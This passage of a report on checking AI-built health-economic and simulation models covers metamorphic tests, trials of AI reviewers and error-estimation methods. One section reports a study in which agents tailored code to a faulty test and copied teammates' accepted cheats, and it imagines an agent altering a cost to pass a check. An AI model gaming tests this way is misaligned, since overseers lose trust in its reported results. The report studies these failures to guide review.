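2. Vouch runs the simulation without the change and checks that it reproduces the recorded history.
3. It makes small changes of the same kind and checks that the results respond as the rules require. For the loan program, it would add an hour to another applicant's form and find that nothing moved.
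4. It records any failure, so that it can reject later answers that depend on the same kind of change.

### What the targeted tests caught

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 62 of the 86 programs. These gave 6,352 answers, of which 277 (4.4%) were wrong.

| Check | Share of questions with a trusted answer | Wrong answers trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's own check | 90.0% | 277 |
| Reproduces history | 85.1% | 207 |
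| General tests, not aimed at the question | 84.9% | 205 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Vouch also rejected 430 of the 6,075 correct answers (7.1%). The history check alone would have rejected 277 of those, because they came from programs that had failed to reproduce history. The targeted tests rejected another 202 wrong answers and 153 correct ones that the history check would have accepted. Adding these tests is worthwhile if a wrong answer could lead to an expensive decision and a person can look into the rejected answers.

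The general tests removed only two more wrong answers than the history check. They changed inputs at random and checked for a response, but lacked the rules for workers and routes that Vouch used. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's generic checks had the same weakness.

Most of the wrong answers (195) came from questions that changed the chances of a case taking each route. In one loan question, a decision point was to send 30% of cases one way and 70% the other. Six programs that had reproduced history perfectly gave the historical finishing time for a particular case, but the correct time was about 44 hours later. Vouch caught them by finding another case that had to switch routes under the new percentages but didn't.

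The benefit was also concentrated on one platform, which produced all 202 wrong answers that only the targeted tests caught. The ordinary coding agent's 16 programs and the Claude programs for manufacturing gave no wrong answers, so the tests only ruled out some of their correct ones.

The records of earlier failures also made Vouch too strict. Once a program had failed a test that removed a particular machine, Vouch rejected every later answer about that machine, even when the answer was right. Repeating the tests for each question caught the same wrong answers and kept 71 more correct ones. It required 1.92 extra runs per question instead of 1.54, which adds little time when a model runs in seconds.

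The test conditions were favourable in some ways. The random numbers that determine outcomes were known in advance, which they wouldn't be in a real business. Claude models also helped write the simulators that supplied the reference answers, so the simulators and the programs being tested could contain the same misreading of the rules. Other agents that saw only the written rules matched all 24 of the loan and pharmacy answers they attempted, which makes a shared misreading less likely but doesn't rule it out.

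### Language models as judges

The researchers also asked language models to judge whether to trust the answers. To make the comparison fair, they had each judge trust as many answers as Vouch did, starting with the ones the judge was most confident about. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged the answers in three ways.

| What Haiku did | Answers judged | Wrong among those it trusted | Wrong among those Vouch trusted |
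|---|---|---|---|
| Read the program and judged each answer | 2,028 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Gave one verdict on a program for each set of records | 6,352 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Could run the program before judging an answer | 679 | 1.4% | 0% |

Judging the whole program worked worst, probably because a program can be right about one kind of change and wrong about another. Being able to run the program helped less than one might expect, partly because Haiku ran it for only 42% of the answers and judged the rest by reading.

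Sonnet 5.5 did better. It judged 101 answers by reading them and trusted 94%, none of them wrong, while Vouch trusted 84%. But the small samples for Sonnet and the open-weight judges contained at most four wrong answers, too few to show whether a stronger language model is as reliable as the targeted tests. Judging one answer is also a much narrower task than reviewing a whole health model.

### Weaker programs and changed rules

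The programs written by three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were far worse, giving wrong answers 69.6% of the time. Most of these programs could not reproduce history. Vouch marked answers to only 4.2% of the questions as trusted, and two of those answers were wrong. It makes sense to rebuild a simulation when most of its answers are wrong.

Vouch was also of little use after the rules changed. The researchers added one worker to a team in the loan and pharmacy processes and reused the Claude programs without rebuilding them. The programs still answered 94% of the questions, and 47% of those answers were wrong. None of the programs could reproduce the outcomes recorded under the new rules, so Vouch rejected everything. The programs probably failed because they had the old number of workers written into their code.

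Rejecting everything was safe but unhelpful. A simpler check did better. Haiku worked out its own answer from the written rules, and the researchers trusted the program only if its answer agreed with Haiku's. This kept answers to 47% of the questions, all of them correct. A second answer worked out from the current rules can help when an old program no longer fits them, but it is better to update the program and test it again.

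When the researchers reworded the rules without changing their meaning, Vouch repeated its tests and accepted answers to 72% of the questions. None of the accepted answers were wrong. The history check alone accepted 35 wrong answers.

### A metamorphic test, worked through

Vouch's targeted tests are metamorphic tests, which compare two runs of a program. The tester may not know the right answer for either run but knows how the two results must be related. For instance, if an applicant takes an hour longer with a form, nothing that happened before the form can change. If a worker is absent, that worker can't start a task.

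For a health model, the tester gets these relations from the specification. One such relation underlies the earlier test that switches off the drug's only way of extending life in the three-state model. If Sick people die at the Well rate of 0.02, both treatments must give the same number of life-years. Everyone in a correct model then has a 98% chance of surviving each year, whichever treatment they get:

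life-years = 0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³ = 2.882 per patient

In the faulty model, people in the Well state who take the drug have only a 1% risk of dying. The share of patients alive on the drug is 99.0% after one year, 98.0% after two and 96.9% after three.

| Life-years per patient | Usual care | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 2.882 | 2.882 |
| Faulty model | 2.882 | 2.938 |

The difference is the 21 extra days of life found earlier. In this example, the tester can also calculate the right answer by hand, but in a larger model, knowing that the two arms must agree would be enough.

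This test can also reveal that the program ignores an input, as the loan program did. If someone had typed the Sick risk of 0.20 directly into the code, life-years would stay at 2.816 for usual care and 2.848 for the drug even when the input changed.

A second test, setting the risk of falling ill to zero, would also catch the fault. The drug then has nothing to prevent, so life-years should again be equal. The correct model gives 2.882 in both arms, while the faulty one gives 2.940 for the drug.

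Neither test would detect a year's care entered as £500 instead of £5,000, because neither involves costs. Another relation does: adding £1,000 to the yearly cost of care should add £480 per patient under usual care and £249 with the drug, since patients spend 0.480 and 0.249 years Sick. But a model with the wrong starting cost would pass this test too, because its costs would still rise by the right amount. Metamorphic tests check how a model responds to changes, so someone still has to compare its starting values with their sources.

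The relations also need to be correct. If trials had shown that the drug protects Well people from other causes of death, the first test would raise a false alarm. A clinician should therefore approve the list of relations before the tester uses it.

### Accepting a model from an agent

An October 2026 study by Frochte and Schmidt offers a broader way to test models against measurements. They treated each agent like an engineering firm hired by a client. The agents modelled five physical devices in Modelica, a language in which a modeller connects components such as springs, motors and batteries. Four of the devices were simulated, and the fifth was a real switching magnet measured in a laboratory.

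The researchers checked each model in several ways:

- whether it consisted of permitted components
- whether its values, such as the mass of a part, agreed with independent ones
- whether its results fitted the measurements, with a systematic error no larger than the measurement noise
- for models with a motor, whether the motor conserved energy
- whether the values in the agent's report matched those in the file

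An expert also read seven of the magnet models.

For the simulated devices, 85 of 138 attempts passed the checks on components and fit. The researchers then tested those 85 models on five experiments that no agent had seen, and 77 passed. The other eight failed because of quantities that could barely be determined from the original measurements, such as the extra force needed to start a sled moving. The energy check found only one faulty model among the 68 with a motor, the one described earlier that produced more energy than it took in.

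The researchers also asked a what-if question by changing the device itself. They increased the mass of a weight on a spring, or the spring's stiffness, by half and made the same change in the agents' models. All 19 models that had passed before still fitted the measurements. A purely statistical model that the researchers had fitted to the original data for comparison had also passed all the experiments on the original device, but its errors on the changed one were at least 274 times the noise. It had no separate value for the mass to adjust, although the researchers could make it work by first translating its coefficients into physical quantities.

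The agents' models of the sled did less well. Only six of the 19 that had fitted the original measurements passed on the changed device, although 11 of the others narrowly failed only one experiment. The original measurements covered too few levels of force to determine how friction worked. More varied data would have helped more than fitting the same data more closely.

Two agents' models of the real magnet performed so similarly that the expert who had built it couldn't tell them apart by their results. After reading the models, the expert judged that one could be adapted to a new design and that the other would have to be fitted again. The first used the magnet's real dimensions, while the second used fitted numbers that matched no part of it. This kind of reading is worthwhile for a model that someone will adapt, as companies do when they take a health model to another country, but may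 not be needed for a model that someone will use only once.

### When no outside data exist

A new drug has no long-term results and an unbuilt factory has no production records, but reviewers can still test parts of a model of either one. They can check the drug model's results for usual care against a patient register, and the factory model's assumed breakdown rates against records from an existing factory.

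Longer-term data from similar patients can also help modellers choose between forecasts. Guyot, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *Extrapolation of Survival Curves from Cancer Trials Using External Information*, warn that curves which fit a trial equally well can give very different gains in life expectancy, and use outside information to narrow the choice. Jackson, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *Extrapolating Survival from Randomized Trials Using External Data*, point out a risk in borrowing data, which is that the modeller must assume how the trial patients differ from the outside group and how survival will develop after the trial. The diabetes model shows how badly old data can mislead. Where no data are available, *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival* suggests adding clinicians' judgements, though the errors in their past estimates justify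 a wide margin of uncertainty.

If a trial has run for three years, the reviewer can give the agent only the first two years of data and compare its forecast for the third year with the actual results. This takes little time because agents build models quickly. The third year's results must be unpublished, because the language model may have seen published ones in training. An accurate forecast for one year doesn't guarantee that the model will be accurate over the next twenty.

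The reviewer should also ask for results from every credible version of the model. In an appraisal of pembrolizumab for cancer of the oesophagus, NICE's committee considered four ways of estimating long-term survival credible. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* reports that these gave gains of 0.50 to 1.07 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per person. If the extra cost were the same in each, the highest cost per QALY gained would be more than twice the lowest.

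It can be hard to guess which design choices matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran simulations of a game in which language models could choose to cooperate. Changing only the layout of the players' instructions shifted the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points with one language model and by one point with another. A Markov model is far less erratic, but the researchers' advice still applies. They recommend varying the design choices to see whether the conclusion holds, and testing most thoroughly when the results will guide policy.

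It also helps to work out how wrong a forecast would have to be to change the decision. The ICER of £33,300 depends on the drug working for all three years:

| How long the drug keeps working | ICER |
|---|---|
| Three years | £33,300 |
| Two years | £40,000 |
| One year | £67,400 |

If the first two years go as predicted, the drug must still cut the risk of falling ill by at least 36% in the third year for the ICER to stay below £35,000. The committee can ask clinicians about that figure, which is easier to judge than a total number of QALYs.

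Some decisions can be provisional. England's Cancer Drugs Fund pays for promising drugs while more data come in, and NICE then reappraises them. NICE's HTA Lab has explored how to make better use of data from patients treated during this period. Outside the fund, according to *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*, thorough reviews are rare and most forecasts go unchecked.

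An organisation can make a later check much easier by saving the exact version of the model and its forecasts, and by recording what result would lead it to reopen the decision. For the three-state model, it would reopen the decision if more than 6.4% of Well patients on the drug fell ill in the third year.

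## Using AI systems as reviewers

Reading a model's formulas is one of the slowest parts of a review, and an AI system can finish a first pass in an hour or two. Several companies tested AI reviewers on health models in 2025 and 2026. Two measures of a reviewer's performance are recall, the share of existing errors that the reviewer finds, and precision, the share of the reviewer's flags that are real errors. Researchers can measure recall only if they know where all the errors are, so several of the teams planted the errors themselves.

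### Forty errors and a five-hour limit

The most direct comparison of AI and human reviewers comes from ConnectHEOR, a London consultancy. In *Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent?*, Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues planted 20 errors in each of two large Excel models, one of a rare disease and one of endometrial cancer, with about 270,000 cells between them. They compared three kinds of reviewer: ConnectHEOR's own AI agent, which can change inputs and recalculate a workbook; a general language model that could not run the workbooks; and two senior health economists, who worked separately and then reconciled their lists. A panel scored every flag without knowing which reviewer had raised it.

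| | ConnectHEOR's agent | Two economists | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found (of 40) | 38 | 22 | 18 |
| Logic errors that depend on recalculation (of 10) | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Precision | 85% | Not reported | 31% |

The general model can't recalculate and, as one would expect, it did worst on the errors that depend on recalculation. Another of the company's trials, *An Agentic AI Model Validator for Automated Quality Check*, gives examples from models that forecast a drug's effect on a health budget. In one, spending on a new treatment did not fall to zero when the agent set its uptake to 0%. In another case, two scenarios with identical inputs produced different costs. Both faults are much easier to find by changing an input than by reading thousands of formulas.

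The economists' score probably reflects the deadline more than their skill, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. *AI Agent for Automated Quality Check of MS Excel Based Cost-Effectiveness Models*, the company's earlier test on two models, does not mention a five-hour limit, and human reviewers found 80% of the planted errors. The agent still did better, finding all 20 errors in one model and 19 of 20 in the other.

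All the authors work for ConnectHEOR, which built the agent. The agent has found at least 95% of the planted errors in each of the company's five trials, but nobody outside the company has published a test of it. The study also doesn't say who chose the errors. If the people who designed the agent's checks also chose the errors, they would tend to choose the kinds the agent looks for.

### False flags in a model with few errors

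The precision figures also depend on how many errors the researchers planted. The agent found 38 errors at 85% precision, which means it raised about seven false flags across the two models. The general model found 18 at 31% precision, which means it raised about 40. People usually report fewer than 20 errors in a real model. If each of the two models had contained only three, and the reviewers had found the same share of them and raised the same number of false flags, both precision figures would have been lower.

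| | Real errors found (of 6) | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectHEOR's agent | 5.7 | 7 | 46% |
| General language model | 2.7 | 40 | 6% |

An economist can tolerate the first result because about half the flags identify a problem. With the second, the economist would have to check 16 flags for every real error and would soon stop reading them carefully. The same problem occurs in code review. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes "systematic overcorrection" by language models that judge whether code meets its requirements.

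### One error at a time, or all at once

Genesis Research, another consultancy, tested a general-purpose language model with no special tools. In *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, Ribes, Szende and colleagues planted 72 errors in a real cancer model with about 91,000 formulas. They made 72 copies with one error each and one copy with all 72. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every copy three times, starting afresh each time.

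| | Found in at least two of three rounds | Found in at least one round |
|---|---|---|
| One error per workbook | 58 (81%) | 64 (89%) |
| All 72 errors in one workbook | 33 (46%) | 51 (71%) |

When each workbook contained one error, a single round of review found 56 to 60 of the 72 errors, or about 80%. If the misses had been random, three rounds together would have missed fewer than one error. They missed eight, so Claude kept missing some errors however often it checked.

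In all 14 errors that Claude missed in most rounds, the altered cell held a valid formula that returned a believable number. Some of the numbers could be checked only against a source. Other cells had a wrong label or unit, or had no similar cells nearby to compare them with. Claude caught nearly all the errors in calculation logic and numbers typed over formulas, and did worst on transcription and units. Typing £500 instead of £5,000 for a year's care in the three-state model is the kind of error it would miss.

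The drop from 58 to 33 is harder to explain, and Ribes and colleagues offer no cause. A review may produce a list of limited length however many errors there are, or some errors may hide others. The rounds differed more when the workbook contained many errors. In that case, 18 errors were found in only one round of three, compared with six when it contained one error at a time, so repeating the review helped more when there were more errors to find. Few finished models contain 72 errors, but an agent's first draft of a large model might contain enough for this to matter.

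Each workbook had one planted error, yet the typical review flagged eight cells. Some of those may have been affected by the same error or contained real faults from the original model, but a person would still have had to look at them all.

The authors did not test a tool of their own, which makes the result easier to trust than most. But they work for a health economics firm, so they have some interest in concluding that human checking "remains essential".

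### Why agreement with people is not recall

The drug company AstraZeneca compared an AI reviewer with human reviewers on models with no deliberately planted errors. *Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models*, by Verhoek, Serip and Zhang, turned TECH-VER and the Canadian tool into a procedure for a Claude agent and tested it on four industry models. The agent found every fault that human reviewers had classed as major or moderate, and agreed with them on 95% of the minor ones. Each review took 28 to 116 minutes and cost $1 to $15.

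The study did not measure recall, although this result sounds like a recall of 100%. Suppose a model contains 20 serious errors and people find 12 of them. An agent that finds the same 12 agrees with the people completely, but it misses the other eight, so its recall is 60%. The agent in the study found some problems that the people had missed, so the human list was incomplete, and nobody knows how many problems both missed.

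An agent that follows the standard checklists is likely to look where people look, so the overlap between the two lists can't settle the question the way it might for two independent inspectors. The study also doesn't report how many of the agent's flags were wrong or how many serious faults the people found, and finding all of five faults would be much weaker evidence than finding all of 50.

In a trial by the firm Pharmacoevidence, Pandey, Kaur and Singh planted 120 errors in 25 health economic models. Their paper, *Automated Technical Verification of Health Economic Models Using a Generative-AI Agent*, reports that the agent detected 88% and took nine minutes per model, compared with 6.2 hours for an expert. However, they judged the agent against the findings of three experienced modellers, so the 88% may be a share of the errors the modellers found rather than of all 120. The agent most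 often missed errors that required judgement about structure, such as an unsuitable method of extending survival curves.

In 2025, Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues automated 13 tests from NICE's checklist in a joint project of NICE and Value Analytics Labs, reported in *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?* A program changed the inputs of the asthma model, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether the results were as expected. Twelve tests passed, and the one with the set-up mistake described earlier failed.

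But people had already checked this model and passed it. A tool that answered "pass" every time would have been right on 12 of the 13 tests, so the trial mainly shows that the AI system didn't raise false alarms on a good model. It correctly reported the one failed test, which is encouraging but is the only evidence that it can detect problems. Most of these tests also don't need a language model to judge the result, since an ordinary script can check, for example, whether QALYs are zero. The language model is more useful for working out how to set up each test in an unfamiliar workbook.

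### An AI reviewer for an AI-built model

A year later, the same company had its AI platform, ValueGen.AI, check a model that an AI system had built. The model estimated the value of the drug semaglutide for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis, a liver disease. Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues' *AI-Driven ISPOR-SMDM Validation of an Excel-Based Cost-Effectiveness Model* reports that the review took 65 minutes.

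All 1,360 formulas ran without an error message. The model passed its own 25 built-in checks and all 11 tests with extreme values, such as setting every utility to zero. Then the platform reviewed the structure and found four problems:

- The model charged for the drug in every living patient, when it should have charged only for those in two particular stages of liver scarring.
- It contained a rate at which patients stop treatment, 12% a year, but never used it.
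- The background risk of death was 1.5% a year at every age, over a 40-year horizon.
- There was no state for patients who receive a liver transplant.

The first two are clearly errors, which the 36 passed checks had missed. The other two could be deliberate simplifications, although a risk of death that doesn't rise over 40 years would be hard to defend. The study calls all four "structural limitations", so someone still has to determine which are errors and which are deliberate.

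The platform also compared the model's result, $10,228 per QALY, with published figures of $42,200 to $44,138, and attributed most of the gap to a lower drug price. Rerunning the model with the published study's price would have tested that explanation in minutes, but the authors don't report doing so. A fourfold gap in a model with two known faults called for that test. The authors also don't say which AI system built the model, and there was no human review for comparison. The trial shows that an AI reviewer can find real faults in an AI-built model that has passed the usual tests, but not what share of the faults it finds.

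### Planted slips and real misreadings

Almost all of this evidence comes from conference abstracts of a few hundred words, which don't list the planted errors or explain how the authors chose them. Most of the authors work for the firm whose tool they tested. An academic comparison is under way at the University of Oslo. In *A Structured AI Code-Review Framework for Validating R-Based Cost-Effectiveness Models*, Geisler has Claude Code and human reviewers check the same R models, which contain some planted errors. The human reviews were still pending when the abstract appeared.

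A more basic difficulty is that the errors planted in the trials are ones people have long made in spreadsheets, such as mistyped numbers, broken references, double counting and wrong discounting. Agents make a different mix of errors. Of the 30 silent errors in the manufacturing study, only the three wrong time units look much like the planted ones. In most of the others, the agent misunderstood the task or the simulator and built a consistent model of the wrong thing. *Why Are HTA Reviewers Still Hunting for Coding Errors?*, another ConnectHEOR trial, reports finding 39 of 40 planted errors and proposes testing naturally occurring errors next.

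Agents' checks of their own work have the same limits. In the welding-workshop case, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira report that every agent found and fixed two to five real faults in its own model, such as a crane that stayed occupied at a full assembly bed. But none of these checks revealed that the specification assigned the wrong crane to one step, because a model with the wrong crane runs smoothly.

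The faults used as examples so far show what a reviewer would need in order to find each kind:

| Fault in the three-state model | ICER it gives | Correct ICER | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug also halves the risk of dying while Well | £24,200 | £33,300 | The specification |
| £500 typed instead of £5,000 for a year's care | £41,800 | £33,300 | The source of the cost |
| Drug charged at the end of the year, though the health service pays at the start | £33,300 | £36,500 | Someone who knows how the health service buys the drug |
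| Drug assumed to work for three years, but works for one | £33,300 | £67,400 | The trial data and a clinician |

A reviewer with only the workbook might question the first fault, because few drugs affect two risks equally, but couldn't be sure it was a fault. The reviewer would have no reason to question the other three.

Researchers could measure a reviewer's recall on the errors that matter for agent-built models by planting misreadings of the specification instead of slips. They could change one sentence of the specification, have an agent build the model from the altered text, and give the reviewer the model with the original text. The model would work and be consistent, but it would differ from the original specification in a way the researchers know. None of these health trials tested reviewers this way.

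### Does an AI reviewer favour its own work?

An AI reviewer may also be too lenient with an AI builder, especially if both are the same language model. Many studies have found that language models score their own answers above those of other models. The early studies are hard to interpret because a model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by counting as bias only the amount by which a model's scores for its own answers exceed reference judgements of their quality.

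Giving an AI judge a detailed marking scheme doesn't remove its bias toward its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias on both programming and health tasks. It was stronger for longer answers and when the judge recognised an answer as its own. A decision model is a very long answer, which is a reason to expect the same bias when an AI system reviews one.

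Finding errors is a different task from scoring an answer, and the evidence on it is more mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap model from another company was no better than Claude at checking Claude's work. Song also had to discard one set of Claude's reviews, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them, and could not verify the other Claude records.

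Ability mattered a lot in Xiang, Zhang and colleagues' *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 problems, then each reviewed both sets. The reviewer could not run the code, and submitted either the original program or a rewrite as the final version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Fixed | Broken | Solved after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
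| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs considerably, so an AI model can be a useful critic of its own work. When it reviewed Claude's programs, however, it broke 13 correct ones and fixed three, so a different company's model is not automatically a good reviewer. Even the best pairing in the table broke five working programs, which is a strong reason not to let any reviewer rewrite a simulation model directly.

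An AI reviewer that judged older models' work accurately may be less accurate on newer models' work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge of freelance projects that the centre had tuned to match human judges on earlier models. On two newer models, it accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of the projects, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model. A judge could discover that the 3D model was crude only by opening its file. Similarly, a reviewer that reads a well-written technical report without opening the workbook can miss faults in the decision model.

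Language models also share mistakes, as the evidence on independently built models showed. Even without favouritism, a reviewer will approve a faulty model if it misreads a sentence the same way the builder did.

### When agents copy a rejected shortcut

A review can have side effects if the agents share files. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In a later one, 94% of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated.

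Vaid then added an AI reviewer that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the same language model as the agents it was checking. It approved only one of 172 cheats. This suggests that a model can reject cheating by agents running on the same model when the rule is clear and the violation is visible in the code. But the rejected programs stayed in the shared record, where later agents could see how to repeat the cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read one cheated as well.

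The risk varies with the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts where it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. Switching to a new agent also reduced cheating. When a new agent took over a second problem with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. Within one continuous conversation, the figures were 70% and 32%.

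These were small programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, an agent that builds a decision model has the same incentive to cheat if it must pass every test. Suppose it replaces £5,000 with £500 to pass NICE's test 14, as in the earlier example, and a reviewer rejects the change. The agent that does the repair should not have the rejected version in its folder. Vaid did not test whether removing that version stops the copying, but it is easy to try.

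### A working procedure

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole. Each step answers a weakness that one of the trials exposed.

1. Choose a reviewer at least as capable as the builder, from a different company if possible, and start it in a fresh session. Try it first on a copy of the model with a few planted faults, including at least one misreading of the specification. The result is a rough measure of recall on this model, which is more useful than a vendor's figure for another one.

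2. Let the reviewer run the model. It should be able to change inputs and recalculate, but only in its own copy, and it should return a list of flags instead of a corrected model. For each flag, it should give the cell or line, the rule or source that the model breaks, and a test that shows the fault. A person can then dismiss an invented reference in seconds.

3. Supply the specification, the table of inputs and the source documents, and ask for a comparison of each rule and number. Ribes and colleagues expect source documents to reduce the errors that Claude missed, though they did not test this. As with a second builder, hold back the first agent's report and log of assumptions until the first list is complete.

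4. Repeat the review in at least three separate sessions and combine the lists. Keeping only the flags that appear in most rounds would shorten the list, but in the Genesis trial it would also have thrown away six errors in the sparse workbooks and 18 in the crowded one.

5. Correct the confirmed errors and review again, since Claude found a much larger share of the errors when there was only one. ConnectHEOR did something similar in *Can a Model Validator Agent Expedite Your Submissions to HTA Bodies*, running its agent on four successive versions of a breast cancer model. The agent raised 41 issues, 12 of them critical, and no critical ones remained on its list before sign-off. An empty list means only that this reviewer can find nothing more. Eight of the 72 errors in the Genesis trial would have survived any of its three rounds.

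6. Have a person rule on every flag as an error, a false alarm or a deliberate choice, and record the reason. In the breast cancer trial, experts decided that four of the flagged items were deliberate. An agent with permission to fix everything on its list would have changed the model's design without anyone deciding to.

The person who rules on the flags has to understand the model, because someone who knows only the specification will tend to dismiss a correct flag on the grounds that the specification says otherwise. People who delegate the whole build may not have that understanding. In *Identical Outputs, Divergent Defensibility*, an analyst took a quiz on each version of a model without seeing the code, and scored 82.5% on the version built piece by piece and 66% on the version the AI system built in a single pass. The analyst also made 14 claims about how the single-pass code worked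 without having verified them, compared with one for the other version. These results come from a single analyst, and language models marked the quiz.

NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025) recommends human oversight in proportion to the risk, by people with relevant expertise. That may mean a clinician for some flags and a programmer for others. It also recommends comparing an AI system's accuracy with typical human error rates as well as with perfection. By that standard, AI reviewers are already worth using, since people working alone found only about 60% of the errors in small spreadsheets. People can best use the time saved to check the specification and the sources, where the errors that AI reviewers miss tend to be.

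## Deciding whether a model may be relied on

Even a thorough review can't show that a model is free of errors, so someone has to decide whether to use it anyway. That decision depends on how many errors are probably left and on what would happen if one of them led to the wrong choice.

### How many errors are left

Suppose models of a certain kind start with five errors on average, a plausible figure given that the 41 NICE appraisals from 2017 had more than three reported errors on average. The number in any one model varies by chance. If errors occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare events happen. If a review finds each error with probability *r*, then:

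errors left on average = 5 × (1 − *r*)

chance that none are left = e^(−5(1 − *r*))

The table applies these formulas to recall figures from the trials of AI reviewers.

| Review | Errors found | Left on average | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two economists with a time limit | 55% | 2.25 | 11% |
| Claude, counting errors found in most rounds | 81% | 0.95 | 39% |
| ConnectHEOR's agent | 95% | 0.25 | 78% |
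| Claude and the economists, if their misses are independent | 91% | 0.43 | 65% |

In the last row, Claude misses 19% of the errors and the economists miss 45% of those, so 8.6% escape both.

The 65% is too optimistic if the reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose one error in ten is impossible for either to find, perhaps because both misread the same sentence of the specification. To reach the same overall scores, Claude must find 90% of the other errors and the economists 61%. Together they would then miss 0.68 errors on average, and the chance that none are left would fall to 51%. If the economists found only errors that Claude also found, their review would add nothing and the chance would be 39%.

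A remaining error matters only if it is large enough to change the decision. The three-state model's ICER is £33,300, so an error that raises it by a little over 5% takes it past NICE's £35,000 limit. If the company cut the drug's price from £2,000 a year to £1,000, the ICER would be £11,900, and an error would have to almost triple it to pass the limit. Suppose one error in four is large enough to change the decision at the higher price, and one in 40 at the lower price. The chance that no such error is left after Claude's review is then 79% at £2,000 and 98% at £1,000, so the same review can be good enough at the lower price but not at the higher one.

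### Estimating the total from two lists

The starting figure of five is only a guess, but the overlap between two reviewers' separate lists can give an estimate for the particular model, as in the earlier example of two inspectors. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish.

If one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and six are on both lists, the overlap implies a total of 20:

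estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different errors, so about four remain unfound.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the reviewers had agreed on five errors instead of six, the estimate would be 24 errors, with seven unfound. If they had agreed on seven, it would be 17, with two unfound.

The estimate is too low when reviewers miss the same things, because errors that neither can find don't affect it. If the model contains six such errors in addition to the other 20, the reviewers' lists are the same, but ten errors remain instead of four.

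Capture-recapture can badly underestimate the number of errors left when the same AI system does both reviews, as the Genesis trial shows. In the 72 workbooks with one error each, Claude found about 58 errors per round. The results imply that an average pair of rounds found 62 errors in total, about 54 of them in both rounds. From these figures, capture-recapture estimates a total of about 62 errors (58 × 58 ÷ 54), which would suggest that almost none were left when there were still ten.

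The formula can instead give far too high a total if the reviewers look for different things. A clinician and a programmer, for example, might find almost none of the same errors because each finds what the other can't. The method works best with two people or systems that both try to check everything but don't think alike.

### Planting errors to measure a review

Seeding, or planting known errors, measures a reviewer's recall directly. Someone outside the review adds ten errors to a copy of the model and keeps the list secret. If the reviewer finds eight of the planted errors and four real ones, the estimated recall is 80%. At that rate, the four real errors would be 80% of a total of five, leaving one to find.

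Planting ten errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's recall. If the reviewer finds eight, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 44% to 97%, so between zero and five real errors could remain.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. If a reviewer finds nine of ten planted typing slips but only one of five planted misreadings of the specification, the overall recall is 67%. But if the agent's real errors are mostly misreadings, the reviewer's recall on real errors is closer to 20%. It is therefore better to report recall for each kind of error, and to plant more of the kinds that agents make.

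Seeding errors works for human reviewers as well as AI systems. Reviewers spend some of their time on errors that weren't in the original model, and a planted error could end up in the final version, so the person who planted the errors should check that every correction goes into the original, not the seeded copy.

### What a wrong choice would cost

How much checking a model needs depends first on how close its result is to the point where the decision would change. The table shows the three-state model's ICER under the alternatives from earlier sections, at both prices.

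| Assumption | ICER at £2,000 a year | ICER at £1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | £33,300 | £11,900 |
| Health service pays for the drug at the start of each year | £36,500 | £13,500 |
| Model counts people halfway through each year | £49,200 | £19,700 |
| Drug works for only one year | £67,400 | £29,600 |

At a price of £2,000, any one of these changes raises the ICER above £35,000. At £1,000, no single change does, although the last two together raise it to £39,600. The price cut makes the decision safer than another week of checking code would.

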